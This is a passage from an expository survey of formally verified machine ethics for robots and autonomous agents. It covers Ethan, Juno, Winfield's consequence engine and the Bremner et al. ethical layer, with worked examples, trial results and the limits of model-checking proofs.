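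The guarantee also covers only the plans available to the agent. If the planner fails to propose an empty field, the agent cannot choose it. The group did not build a general planner, and instead wrote the prototype's plans into the software for each emergency. The verified properties ensure that the agent tries its plans in an acceptable order, but not that it has time to try three of them before an aircraft approaching head-on reaches it.

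### Checking the rules as well as the program

In the brake-failure emergency, an aircraft lining up for take-off loses its brakes while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards the other aircraft. The text of *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the worst outcome (4) and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the least bad (1), so the agent turns left. The paper's code listing reverses these ranks, probably because of a slip in preparing the paper. An agent that used the printed ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft, and AJPF could still prove that it followed its policy.

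*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of property. The first kind, which includes the four intruder properties, checks that the program carries out its ethical theory correctly. The second kind checks the rules themselves, by describing a situation in which people agree on the right answer and testing whether the agent chooses it.

The example used to check the rules adds a fourth option to the emergency landing, an empty field where landing violates no principle. The model checker AJPF tried every combination of available sites and checked, for instance, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it could not use the empty field. A reversed ranking would fail such a check, because the agent would prefer the field with people in it to the road. But engineers have to think of the right situations to check, and people may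 not agree on the right answer to a real dilemma.

### Changing contexts and other ethical theories

An Ethan agent is in exactly one context at a time, and its designers must know every context in advance. Suppose two contexts overlap, and one ranks damaging the aircraft at 1 and flying too low at 2, while the other ranks damaging the aircraft at 1 and frightening livestock at 2. The agent then has no basis for comparing flying too low with frightening livestock.

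In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues let several contexts apply at once. Their system, Juno, starts from a default set of values. Each context consists of a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to make while the condition is true. Juno repeatedly updates its beliefs, applies the changes for every context that holds, works out which actions are permissible and performs one of them. The design prevents conflicts, rather than resolving them, by forbidding contexts that can overlap from assigning different values to the same thing.

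The test case is a smart home. In a simplified version, having the lights off scores +1 because it saves electricity, and poor visibility scores −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. The home therefore leaves a light on in the evening, when turning it off would score 1 − 10 = −9, and turns it off at night, when doing so scores 1 + 0 = 1.

Juno can also switch between ethical theories. Its utilitarian reasoner permits only the actions with the highest total value. Its Kantian reasoner applies the principle that nobody may be treated merely as a means to an end. It forbids any action that achieves a goal by affecting someone, unless achieving one of the action's goals also benefits that person.

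With the utilitarian reasoner, the home switches on a games console to quiet noisy children if a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. With the Kantian reasoner, it does so only for the presents, because the children benefit from those. The Kantian reasoner cannot rank the actions it permits, so on an ordinary evening it would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Juno therefore uses the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions the Kantian one permits.

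The group then used AJPF to check one safety property:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

The diamond means "eventually" and D means that the agent attempts the action. The property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. AJPF ran through every possible combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. However, the property includes no deadline. Like the aircraft's guarantee, it also depends on what the agent believes, so it would still hold if a broken smoke detector kept the agent from learning about a fire.

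A third theory, the doctrine of double effect, caused a real failure. Dennis and Fisher explain in their 2024 paper that Dennis's example of a smart home that won't turn on the lights for an evacuation came from the development of Juno. The developers had given "lights on" a value of −1 and "people are safe" a value of +10, so turning on the lights and evacuating had a positive total. But the doctrine also forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. At night, people need the lights on to see their way out, so the home treated the lights as a forbidden means of saving the residents.

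Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that explicit rules need verification even after the people affected have approved them. Every rule in the example looks sensible, and someone could easily approve all of them without noticing that together they trap people in a burning house. Even the developers could not initially agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to a separate consequence, electricity consumption, which does not help anyone to leave.

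### Governors as separate agents

Ethan's ethical reasoning is part of how the agent selects its plans, so it is less separate than Arkin's governor, which checks what other software proposes. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher propose a more modular design. An ethical arbiter receives the robot's options and chooses among them using explicit rules, which engineers could write as a BDI agent. Several evidential reasoners each supply the arbiter with facts about one ethical feature. For example, a simulator might predict collisions, while a different program estimates risks to privacy, which a simulation of movement cannot detect.

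This would let engineers verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. It would not make the evidence more accurate. The group has since built a governor as a BDI agent for a robot that ranks its possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, describe an automated way to build a deontic logic model of an autonomous system, in which every action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They then use a model checker to answer questions written in computation tree logic, which can express possibilities as well as certainties. An engineer could ask, for example, whether an aircraft always has at least one permissible way to land. Ghosh and Smith built a prototype and measured how much computation it needs. Drechsler and Plump (2026) report in *Formal Raising* that a later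 chapter by Ghosh and Smith extends the approach to changing contexts and groups of agents, with an unmanned aircraft as the case study.

People may find it easier to agree on three categories than on a full ranking. However, the categories alone do not determine what an aircraft should do when every option is forbidden, a situation Ethan's ranks address.

Drechsler and Plump's small program keeps the ranks and adds two features. Designers can mark some rules as strict, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative breaks none. If two actions tie at every rank, the program reports that its rules do not settle the choice, and other software can then ask a person. Waiting for an answer would suit an office assistant better than an aircraft that has only seconds to act.

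### Who can change the policy

Ethan and Juno offer verification without protection from tampering. An Ethan agent cannot choose its own policy, but Dennis and colleagues describe nothing that would stop someone with access to the program from editing the policy. They keep the ranks secret from the planner, but this does not reduce the planner's influence. An intruder who controlled the planner could steer the aircraft into a crowd by leaving "people" off a landing site's label.

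The developer of a later module could also bypass the policy without changing it. Ordinary plans carry no ethical labels, and the agent uses them before it requests new plans. A harmful plan added to the ordinary library would therefore count as ethical, and the four intruder properties would still hold.

Juno's designers expect users to change its values, for instance when parents change their minds about screen time. If a change would stop Juno from evacuating the home in a fire, AJPF can show the user a sequence of events that leads to this failure. This protects against careless changes if someone runs the check. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher suggested that a system whose values adapt to its users could re-verify itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

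None of this would stop someone who wants the home to behave badly. In the Juno paper, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the same techniques could produce deliberately unethical behaviour, though they hope clear, readable rules will make such systems harder to deploy. Drechsler and Plump propose verifying access rules too, such as "only authenticated teachers may change priorities", but leave this to future work.

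## Robots that simulate consequences before acting

An Ethan agent can avoid a plan that would hurt people only if its planner has labelled the plan correctly. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave their robot a simulator so that it could predict the harm itself. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls that until 2014 he thought ethical robots were impossible. He changed his mind partly by thinking about a simple case in which someone is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who intervenes must be willing to help and able to predict the fall. Engineers could already make such predictions with the simulators they routinely use to test robot code before running it on real machines.

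### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call their simulator and the software around it a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats four steps every half second:

1. It lists the actions the robot could take next.
2. It simulates each action from the current positions of the robot and the person, to predict what happens to both.
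3. It gives each prediction two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person.
4. It applies a fixed rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller, which acts on it.

The scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4. Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Prediction |
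|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the person in the least danger. Here the person's score varies with the robot's action, so the robot moves ahead right and bumps into them.

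A conventional safety system would have stopped the robot and let the person fall. The consequence engine scores standing still like any other action, so it can rate doing nothing as harmful. Winfield and his co-authors note that this resembles the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They don't claim that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical.

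### Keeping one robot out of a hole

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One e-puck, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine. Another, called H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned away from obstacles, so A could rescue H by getting in its way.

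The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate roughly 300 seconds of movement every half second. The team simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, which left time to test about 30 actions. Each action was a move to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's goal. With so many actions, the team replaced the simple rule with a weighted sum that gave higher scores to points near the goal, and gave more weight to points near H when the simulation showed H in danger.

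When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the team added H, A left its route each time, deflected H from the hole and then continued to its goal.

These results show that a simple robot can run the whole loop fast enough to act on its predictions, but the conditions were very favourable. An overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, a laptop ran the simulator, and the team had programmed the hole's location in advance. H also reliably turned away from obstacles, but a person looking at their phone might trip over the robot and still fall into the hole.

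The engine assumed that H would continue straight at its current speed. H did not drive perfectly straight, but the engine restarted its prediction from the latest positions every half second, so its errors shrank as the two robots approached each other.

### When two robots need rescuing

The team then added a second stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins began at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. A blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), gives the results of 33 runs:

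| Stand-ins rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A had time to save at least one of them. In the failed runs, it started towards one stand-in, detected that the other was also in danger and changed course, sometimes until it was too late to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. It happened because the engine made a new choice every half second, regardless of its previous one. Choosing again this way had corrected prediction errors in the earlier trial, but here it also prevented A from committing to a rescue.

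The successes depended heavily on chance. The e-pucks never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and A was already moving to help it when the engine detected danger to the other. If A completed the first rescue quickly, it occasionally had time for the second.

Winfield and his co-authors deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves. This is reasonable when the two differ in a way that might matter morally, but the stand-ins were identical, and a robot can commit to a choice without a theory of whose life matters more. Even a coin toss would probably have saved more of them, provided A ignored the other stand-in until it had finished the first rescue.

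### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, developed the engine into what they call an ethical layer, which can supervise many kinds of robot controller. One module generates possible actions, a second predicts their outcomes and a third evaluates them. The first module can generate actions that the ordinary controller never would. For example, if the robot is about to open a door into someone, the module could add a spoken warning to the options. Vanderelst and Winfield also designed a fourth module to explain the robot's choices to people, but did not build it.

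In their test version, one of two locations is dangerous. The layer predicts how far from the danger the person and the robot will each end up, and converts each distance d, in metres, into a safety score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and almost 1 beyond 75 centimetres. The layer treats a person as in danger if their score is 0.75 or less, which means they would end up within about 36 centimetres of the spot. An action's total is the person's score, plus the robot's if the person is safe and has given no order. When the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the location with the best total.

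Suppose a person is walking towards the danger while the robot heads for a safe place two metres from it. The robot can carry on, or it can block the person's path at one of two points. The robot and the person stop when they are half a metre apart.

| Robot's action | Person's final distance | Robot's final distance | Person's score | Robot's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 m | 2 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
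| Block the path early | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| Block the path late | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.15 |

If the robot carries on, the person is in danger, so the robot's own perfect score does not count. The other two actions both protect the person, and the robot chooses the early one mainly because it is safer for the robot.

The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), calculates the total differently. When the person is safe, the total omits their score and includes only the robot's score and an adjustment for whether the robot obeys any order. As printed, this formula can rank the robot's safety above the person's. Suppose nobody has given an order and the robot has two options. It can stop the person 0.3 metres from the danger while staying well clear itself, or stop them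 0.6 metres from the danger by standing 0.1 metres from it. The first option leaves the person in danger and scores 0.62. The second keeps them safe but scores no more than 0.18, so the robot chooses the first. The 2016 formula avoids this because an action that keeps the person safe always totals more than 0.75 and any other action totals 0.75 or less.

### Tests with two Naos

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer on a Nao humanoid, with a second Nao standing in for the human. The layer inferred the second Nao's destination from the direction it was facing. The tests checked whether the robot prioritized Asimov's laws correctly: human safety first, then obedience, then its own safety.

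| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is dangerous, and nobody gives an order | It went to the safe location instead |
| The stand-in orders it to the dangerous location | It obeyed |
| The stand-in walks towards the dangerous location | It blocked the stand-in, then went to its own goal |
| The same, but the stand-in has ordered the robot to the other location | It blocked the stand-in first, then obeyed |

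The robot passed all four tests with the same code. But the stand-in for a person walked at only about 0.03 metres per second, and the robot at 0.08. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would be 15 times as fast as the robot, so the robot could rarely intercept that person.

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield also reported a test in which two stand-ins walked towards two dangerous locations at different speeds. The robot went to the slower stand-in every time, although a sensible rescuer would usually save the faster one first and then try to reach the slower one.

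This happens because the layer adds the two stand-ins' scores but evaluates only one action at a time, so it doesn't check whether the robot could save both. It predicts that whichever stand-in the robot leaves will reach the danger and score 0.08. The robot can usually stop the slower one farther from danger. For example, the slower one would score 1.00 if stopped 1 metre away, and the faster one 0.92 if stopped 0.5 metres away, so saving the slower one gives the higher total.

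Vanderelst and Winfield did not foresee this behaviour and acknowledge that people could consider it unethical. They propose formal verification as the remedy, but this would help only if someone thought to check whether the robot puts the more urgent rescue first.

### Rewriting the engine to verify it

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher had already tried to verify the consequence engine with Winfield in 2015. They used AJPF, the model checker that runs an agent's actual program. AJPF requires Java, but Winfield's team had written the engine in Python, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote it as a small agent program in less than a week. The new engine uses a simulation to predict the outcome of every available action. It selects the actions that do the least harm to humans and, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it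 closest to its goal.

They also had to replace the arena with a 5×5 grid, because a real arena has infinitely many possible positions and AJPF can handle only a finite number. The hole is in the central square, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human who needs help. Dennis and colleagues then proved, for each human, the weaker property that the human does not fall if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

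They exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls, while human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875. From these figures it is possible to compare the grid with the e-puck trials:

| Outcome | E-pucks, 33 runs | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Neither falls | 9% | 28% |
| One falls | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |

The results differ mainly because the grid is much simpler. An e-puck takes several seconds to reach another e-puck standing in for a human, and it can change course on the way. On the grid, the robot gets there in one step and cannot dither, so model checking this program could never have revealed dithering, the main failure in the experiment. The humans also move differently. On the grid they move or stay at random, whereas the e-pucks standing in for them drove steadily and differed only slightly in when and where they started.

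Another detail of the rewritten program puts human 2 at a disadvantage. The robot cannot detect danger until a human has moved, and its first step always takes it to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocks its path to human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among suitable squares.

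The figure of 0.71875 is therefore exact only for this program on this grid, and is not an estimate of how often an e-puck would fail. The weaker property also needs careful interpretation, since it holds for human 2 even though human 2 usually falls. In the runs where human 2 falls, the robot never has a safe path while human 2 is in danger, so the fall does not violate the property.

### Checking the ranking on its own

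In a second check, Dennis and colleagues dropped the grid and gave the engine four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. AJPF checked all 65,536 resulting cases. It proved, for example, that the engine selects an action it predicts will make a human fall only if it predicts that every other action will too.

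This result is more useful because it holds for any environment and any simulator that supplies outcomes of these kinds. It guarantees that the rewritten engine applies its ranking correctly to the predictions. It does not automatically extend to the original e-pucks, whose program used weighted sums.

The ranking is crude because it puts any harm to humans above any harm to the robot, so the robot would drive into a hole and destroy itself to avoid gently bumping someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions or adjust to different contexts. The engine also evaluates one action at a time, so it can choose an action that looks harmless but leaves the robot with only bad options. The team hoped to run the verifiable version on physical robots, and a 2019 redesign achieved this.

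### Predicting what people will do

A proof about the ranking cannot show that the simulator predicts people's behavior correctly. If the simulator predicts that a child will stop when the robot blocks the way, but the child runs around the robot, the engine can follow its rule perfectly and still fail to prevent an accident.

Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of the ethical layer. Their model assumes that the person walks in a straight line, is less safe closer to the danger, stops when within half a metre of the robot, and wants the robot to follow orders. They argue that a robot with a limited job needs only a limited model. As evidence, they cite a shopping assistant that predicts when a customer would welcome an approach, and a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts them out of bed.

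This is plausible for physical movement in a familiar place, but harder to apply to other kinds of harm. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that the layer could also manage the Andersons' medication reminders, with a health worker or a database, rather than the robot, supplying the predicted harm of a missed dose.

The design does little to protect the engine either. Winfield and his co-authors note that the robot can work normally without the engine, so anyone who removes it still has a working robot.

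### Winfield's later doubts

Winfield wrote in a 2015 Robohub article that his robot was "not very" ethical. He had asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who concluded that the robot could take account of the consequences of actions, which are one kind of moral consideration. She did not conclude that it could choose the right action all things considered. Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it has no choice but to follow the harm-reduction rules in its program. He still thought robots of this kind had huge potential for good.

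His main worry since then has been security. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he says that two years earlier he thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he had since come to doubt whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all, because unscrupulous people might tamper with their ethics.

In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world and that there probably would not be any for some years. He considers it much more urgent to work out how people should design and use robots responsibly.

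## An ethical layer verified and tested on a real robot

Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the consequence engine before they could verify it in 2015, and the verified version never ran on a robot. Four years later, the same team and Paul Bremner, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, built an ethical layer that they could both verify and run on a robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, they call it the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning, and note in a footnote that they tested it only in a simple laboratory scenario.

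The claim is plausible, partly because there were so few candidates. By the paper's count, the only real robots with any moral principles were the Andersons' medication robot, Bringsjord's akratic robot and the Bristol group's own earlier machines. The Ethan aircraft had proofs, but it was a hypothetical system written in a specialised programming language. However, the new proofs cover only one of the layer's four modules.

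### When every proposed task is harmful

Suppose a person is walking towards a dangerous object, A, and a robot's ordinary controller generates only two possible tasks, walking to A or walking to another object, B. Vetoing both would leave the robot standing still as the person reached A, so some part of the software has to generate another task, such as stepping into the person's path.

In the e-puck experiments, the engine tested all 30 points on a grid. Bremner and colleagues argue that this approach works only when there are few possible tasks. The approach also required changes to the robot's main controller, which undermines the idea of a separate module that engineers can test on its own. Their layer generates extra tasks itself, but only when every task the controller proposes would leave the person in danger.

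They put the layer between the part of the controller that chooses tasks and the part that turns tasks into movements. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. The controller sends its candidate tasks. The simulation module predicts how each would turn out, including how far the person and the robot would each end up from danger.
2. The decision module checks whether any task keeps the person far enough from danger. If none does, it calls the planner module.
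3. The planner adds three tasks, each of which is to walk to a point on the person's predicted path. The first point is the earliest one the robot can reach before the person, and the other two are evenly spaced farther along. The simulation module tests these tasks too.
4. The decision module compares all the tasks and passes the best one on.

The fourth module is a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It logs positions, predictions, the decision module's beliefs and the result of each comparison. Bremner and colleagues took their account of the robot's decisions directly from these logs.

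The simulation is as simple as the earlier layer's. People walk in a straight line and stop within half a metre of the robot. The simulation predicts where a person is going by extending their direction of travel and picking the object closest to that line. The robot has a list of dangerous objects, and the simulation assumes that people do not know which objects are dangerous.

### Asimov's laws as a ranking of tasks

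Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws as a test code because the laws are simple and well known, but they give them no special status. They note, for example, that the laws provide no way to choose between two people in danger when the robot can save only one.

The previous version of the layer added its predictions together into a single score for each action. Bremner and colleagues dropped this method because people find it hard to see why one total beats another, and because a model checker needs a finite number of cases. The new decision module compares tasks in pairs, one measure at a time, and stops at the first measure that separates them:

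1. Which task leaves the person farther from danger? (first law)
2. If a human has given an order, which task leaves the robot closer to where it was told to go? (second law)
3. Which task leaves the robot farther from danger? (third law)
4. If the person is close to danger, which task involves less walking? If not, which task gives the robot longer to wait before the person arrives?

The team added the fourth step. A Nao can fall over when it walks, so a shorter walk is safer, while a longer wait leaves more room for prediction errors.

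Each law also has a threshold, and two tasks tie on a law if both meet it. In most of the trials, meeting the thresholds meant keeping the person and the robot each at least 1.5 metres from danger, and getting the robot within half a metre of the ordered destination. If either task misses the threshold, the one that does better on that law wins. Without thresholds, a tiny change in a sensor reading could reverse the decision.

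The distances in this example are invented, but they fit the trials:

| Task | Person's final distance from danger | Robot's final distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to A (dangerous) | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Walk to B (safe) | 0.5 m | 1.8 m |
| Block the path early | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Block the path midway | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Block the path late | 1.2 m | 0.7 m |

The controller proposes only the first two tasks. Both leave the person within 1.5 metres of danger, so the decision module calls the planner, which adds the other three. Blocking early beats blocking late on the first law, because 1.9 metres passes the threshold and 1.2 metres does not. Blocking midway also passes, so it ties with blocking early. Nobody has given an order, so the module goes on to the third law. The two tied tasks both leave the robot within 1.5 metres of danger, but blocking early leaves it farther away, so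 the robot blocks early.

If a human has ordered the robot to walk to A, the second law applies before the third. Neither blocking early nor blocking midway brings the robot within half a metre of A, but blocking midway brings it closer, so the robot chooses that task. The first law has priority, but it doesn't affect the choice once both tasks pass its threshold. The order therefore makes the robot step in later and lets the person get 30 centimetres closer to the danger.

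### Five trials with two Naos

The team tested the layer on a Nao in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with a second Nao standing in for the person. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the robot did not have to locate them with its own sensors.

Four of the five trials repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier tests of self-preservation, obedience and rescue, and the robot passed them again.

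In the rescue trials, the simulation predicted walking times inaccurately, so the robot reached the stand-in from the side instead of waiting in its path. The layer kept correcting the target as it made new decisions, and the stand-in still stopped in time.

For the fifth trial, the team switched on the fourth step of the comparison and, because the arena was small, lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre. The robot chose the midway point because it allowed a longer wait, and it met the stand-in squarely on its path but much closer to the danger. In the example above, the third law settles the choice under the old thresholds before waiting time is considered, but under the new ones blocking early and blocking midway tie on both the first and third laws, so waiting time decides. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of the new step and the new thresholds.

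Bremner and colleagues describe one trial for each condition and call it representative of several. They do not give the number of runs or a success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the robot was, especially since the 33 e-puck runs had varied so much with the same program. None of the new trials had two stand-ins in danger, the situation in which the earlier robots did badly.

The Naos again walked far more slowly than people do, with the stand-in moving at about 0.02 metres per second and the robot at about 0.04 metres per second. In most trials, the team counted a robot as having met danger if it came within 1 metre of the dangerous object, so the 1.5-metre threshold left a half-metre margin. The stand-in would take 25 seconds to cross that margin, enough time for the layer to make about 25 new decisions. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second would cross it in 0.4 seconds,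 possibly before the layer made a new decision.

### What the team proved

The team wrote the decision module with BDIPython, a library they had built for writing BDI agents in Python. Many roboticists use Python, but few know the specialised agent languages. A separate program translates BDIPython agents into a form AJPF can check. Automatic translation should keep the model closer to the robot's code than the hand-written 2015 model was, and the team can reuse the translator for other agents.

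AJPF then tested the decision module with every possible combination of comparison results. Under each of the three laws, either task in a pair can be better, or the two can tie. The model contains no distances, so the number of cases is finite and the results do not depend on the arena.

AJPF verified three properties, which compare the task the module selects with an alternative:

- **First law:** the alternative would not have been safer for the person.
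- **Second law:** if the alternative would have left the robot closer to its ordered destination, it would have put the person in more danger.
- **Third law:** if the alternative would have been safer for the robot, it would have left the robot farther from its ordered destination or put the person in more danger.

"Safer" and "closer" include the thresholds, so a person 1.9 metres from danger counts as no safer than one at 1.6 metres.

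Two of the three formulas printed in the paper do not match its explanation of them, probably because of mistakes made while preparing it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) placed files that can be used to repeat the checks in a public archive at the University of Liverpool, under the same title as the paper.

None of the five trials used exactly the rules that AJPF checked, though the versions differ only slightly. The team verified the rules that apply when a human has given an order, with the fourth step included. The fourth step was off in the two trials with an order, and nobody gave an order in the trial that used it.

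### From two tasks to three

With two tasks, each check took less than a minute on a desktop computer. A third task made the problem far larger, an effect known as state explosion. Two tasks form one pair, and each of the three laws has three possible results for that pair, giving 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, giving 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The fourth step and the module's reasoning add many more states.

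| Tasks | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Results must be consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The team also tried to prove that the module eventually selects a task. The other three properties apply only once it has selected one, so a module that never selected a task would satisfy all three but leave the robot useless.

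This check failed quickly. The module selects a task only if that task beats every other task, but AJPF could supply results that no real set of distances would produce. For example, the first task could beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. No task then beats both of the others, so the module selects none.

The team removed such cases with two assumptions. One is that each comparison is transitive, so if the first task beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. The other is that the overall ranking is also transitive and no two tasks can beat each other. For three tasks, the first assumption alone rules out 8 of the 27 possible sets of results for each law. With these assumptions, AJPF verified the three original properties. Verifying that the module always selects a task took about three days.

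Both assumptions are reasonable, and the team gives informal proofs that they hold for real distances. The model also assumes that two tasks never tie on walking distance or waiting time. If two tasks tied on every measure, neither would rank above the other, and the module might select nothing. Exact ties are unlikely when distances come from camera measurements, but they would be more likely if the simulation gave the same default waiting time to two tasks that involve no waiting.

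### Whether three tasks are enough

Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner generates three. But the planner adds its tasks to those the controller has already proposed. In the rescue trial, the controller had proposed two, so the decision module compared five tasks.

Five tasks form ten pairs, so the three laws alone allow 3³⁰ combinations of results, or about 200 trillion, before any assumptions. The team could not have checked this case with the same method.

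The proofs extend to any number of tasks, at least for the rule itself, because the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others in a separate comparison. Whatever is proved about the selected task and one alternative therefore holds for every alternative. If the ranking is also transitive and has no ties, any finite list has one task at the top.

The argument would not reveal a mistake in the Python code that carries out the rule. For example, if the loop through the list of tasks stopped after the third, the robot might never consider the best of five. AJPF would not detect this mistake either, even with five tasks, because the translation replaces the loop with a logical formula.

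Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that AJPF is a poor fit here. It is slow because it is designed to run a system's real code, but here it checks only a model of that code. They suggest building a model checker for Python, or running BDIPython in Jython, a version of Python that runs on the Java virtual machine. When Dennis and Fisher discussed the work again in 2024, they described the same checks with two and three tasks.

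### What lies outside the proof

The proofs treat the result of each comparison as an input, so they do not cover the Python code that takes two distances and works out which is better. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in the first-law comparison, the robot would prefer tasks that put people in danger, and AJPF would still verify every property. Read literally, the paper's printed definition makes a similar mistake and ranks the task that leaves the person closer to danger as better. The robot did the opposite in the trials, so the mistake is presumably only in the paper.

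The proof doesn't cover the thresholds either. If someone sets the person's danger threshold to zero, every task counts as safe for the person, so the decision module never calls the planner and the robot ignores anyone who walks towards danger. All the verified properties still hold. Bremner and colleagues recognise that the robot's ethics depend on the thresholds as well as the rules. They point out that the thresholds have clear labels, so people can see what each one does. This improves on the earlier layer, where a person had to understand a formula to predict how a change would affect the robot.

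The decision module also relies on the simulation to predict where people are going. Because the simulation assumes that everyone is walking towards an object, it cannot represent someone who is passing by. A person on the way to a door could seem to be heading for object A, and the robot might block them for no reason.

Testing can find some mistakes that the proofs do not cover, and it does not always need a detailed simulation. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. A simple simulation reproduced all but one of them, although reproducing a known software bug is easier than predicting what a pedestrian will do next.

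The planner limits the layer in another way, because the decision module can choose only from the tasks it receives. This planner never proposes shouting a warning, though that might stop the person sooner than a robot standing in their path. Bremner and colleagues say the planner's three points are unlikely to include the best solution even in their simple arena. They suggest using machine learning to search for better tasks. But most such methods optimize a single score, so the team would have to design one that agrees with the ranking of the laws.

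Even a perfect implementation of Asimov's laws might not be what people want. Dennis and Fisher note that the team did not check the laws against the values of the people affected. For instance, the second law (obey orders) ranks above the third (protect yourself), so a careless order can send an expensive robot into a hole, even though its owner might prefer that it refuse.

Bremner and colleagues describe no safeguard against altering the ethical layer. Anyone who can edit its Python files can presumably change a threshold, swap the order of two laws or remove the planner. A later developer could also write a module that bypasses the layer by sending tasks straight to the part of the controller that moves the robot.

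### Checking assumptions while the robot runs

An assumption that makes verification possible can prove false once the robot is in use. Bremner and colleagues suggest a monitor to detect this, and they cite work that some of them were doing with researchers in Genoa. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the idea with AJPF. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a much longer account.

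In the 2021 version, engineers write their assumptions in a small language that resembles English. It has three kinds of statement:

- The agent has one belief only while it has another.
- One belief or action comes before another belief.
- An action causes a belief.

A compiler turns a single list of assumptions into both the simplified environment that AJPF uses for the proof and a monitor that follows the agent's beliefs and actions while the system runs. If something happens that the assumptions rule out, the monitor reports that the proof does not cover the current situation.

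Ferrando and colleagues first tried this on a program for a car's cruise control. They assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. These assumptions cut the model from 7,378 states to 2,947 and the checking time from about 12 minutes to less than 5.

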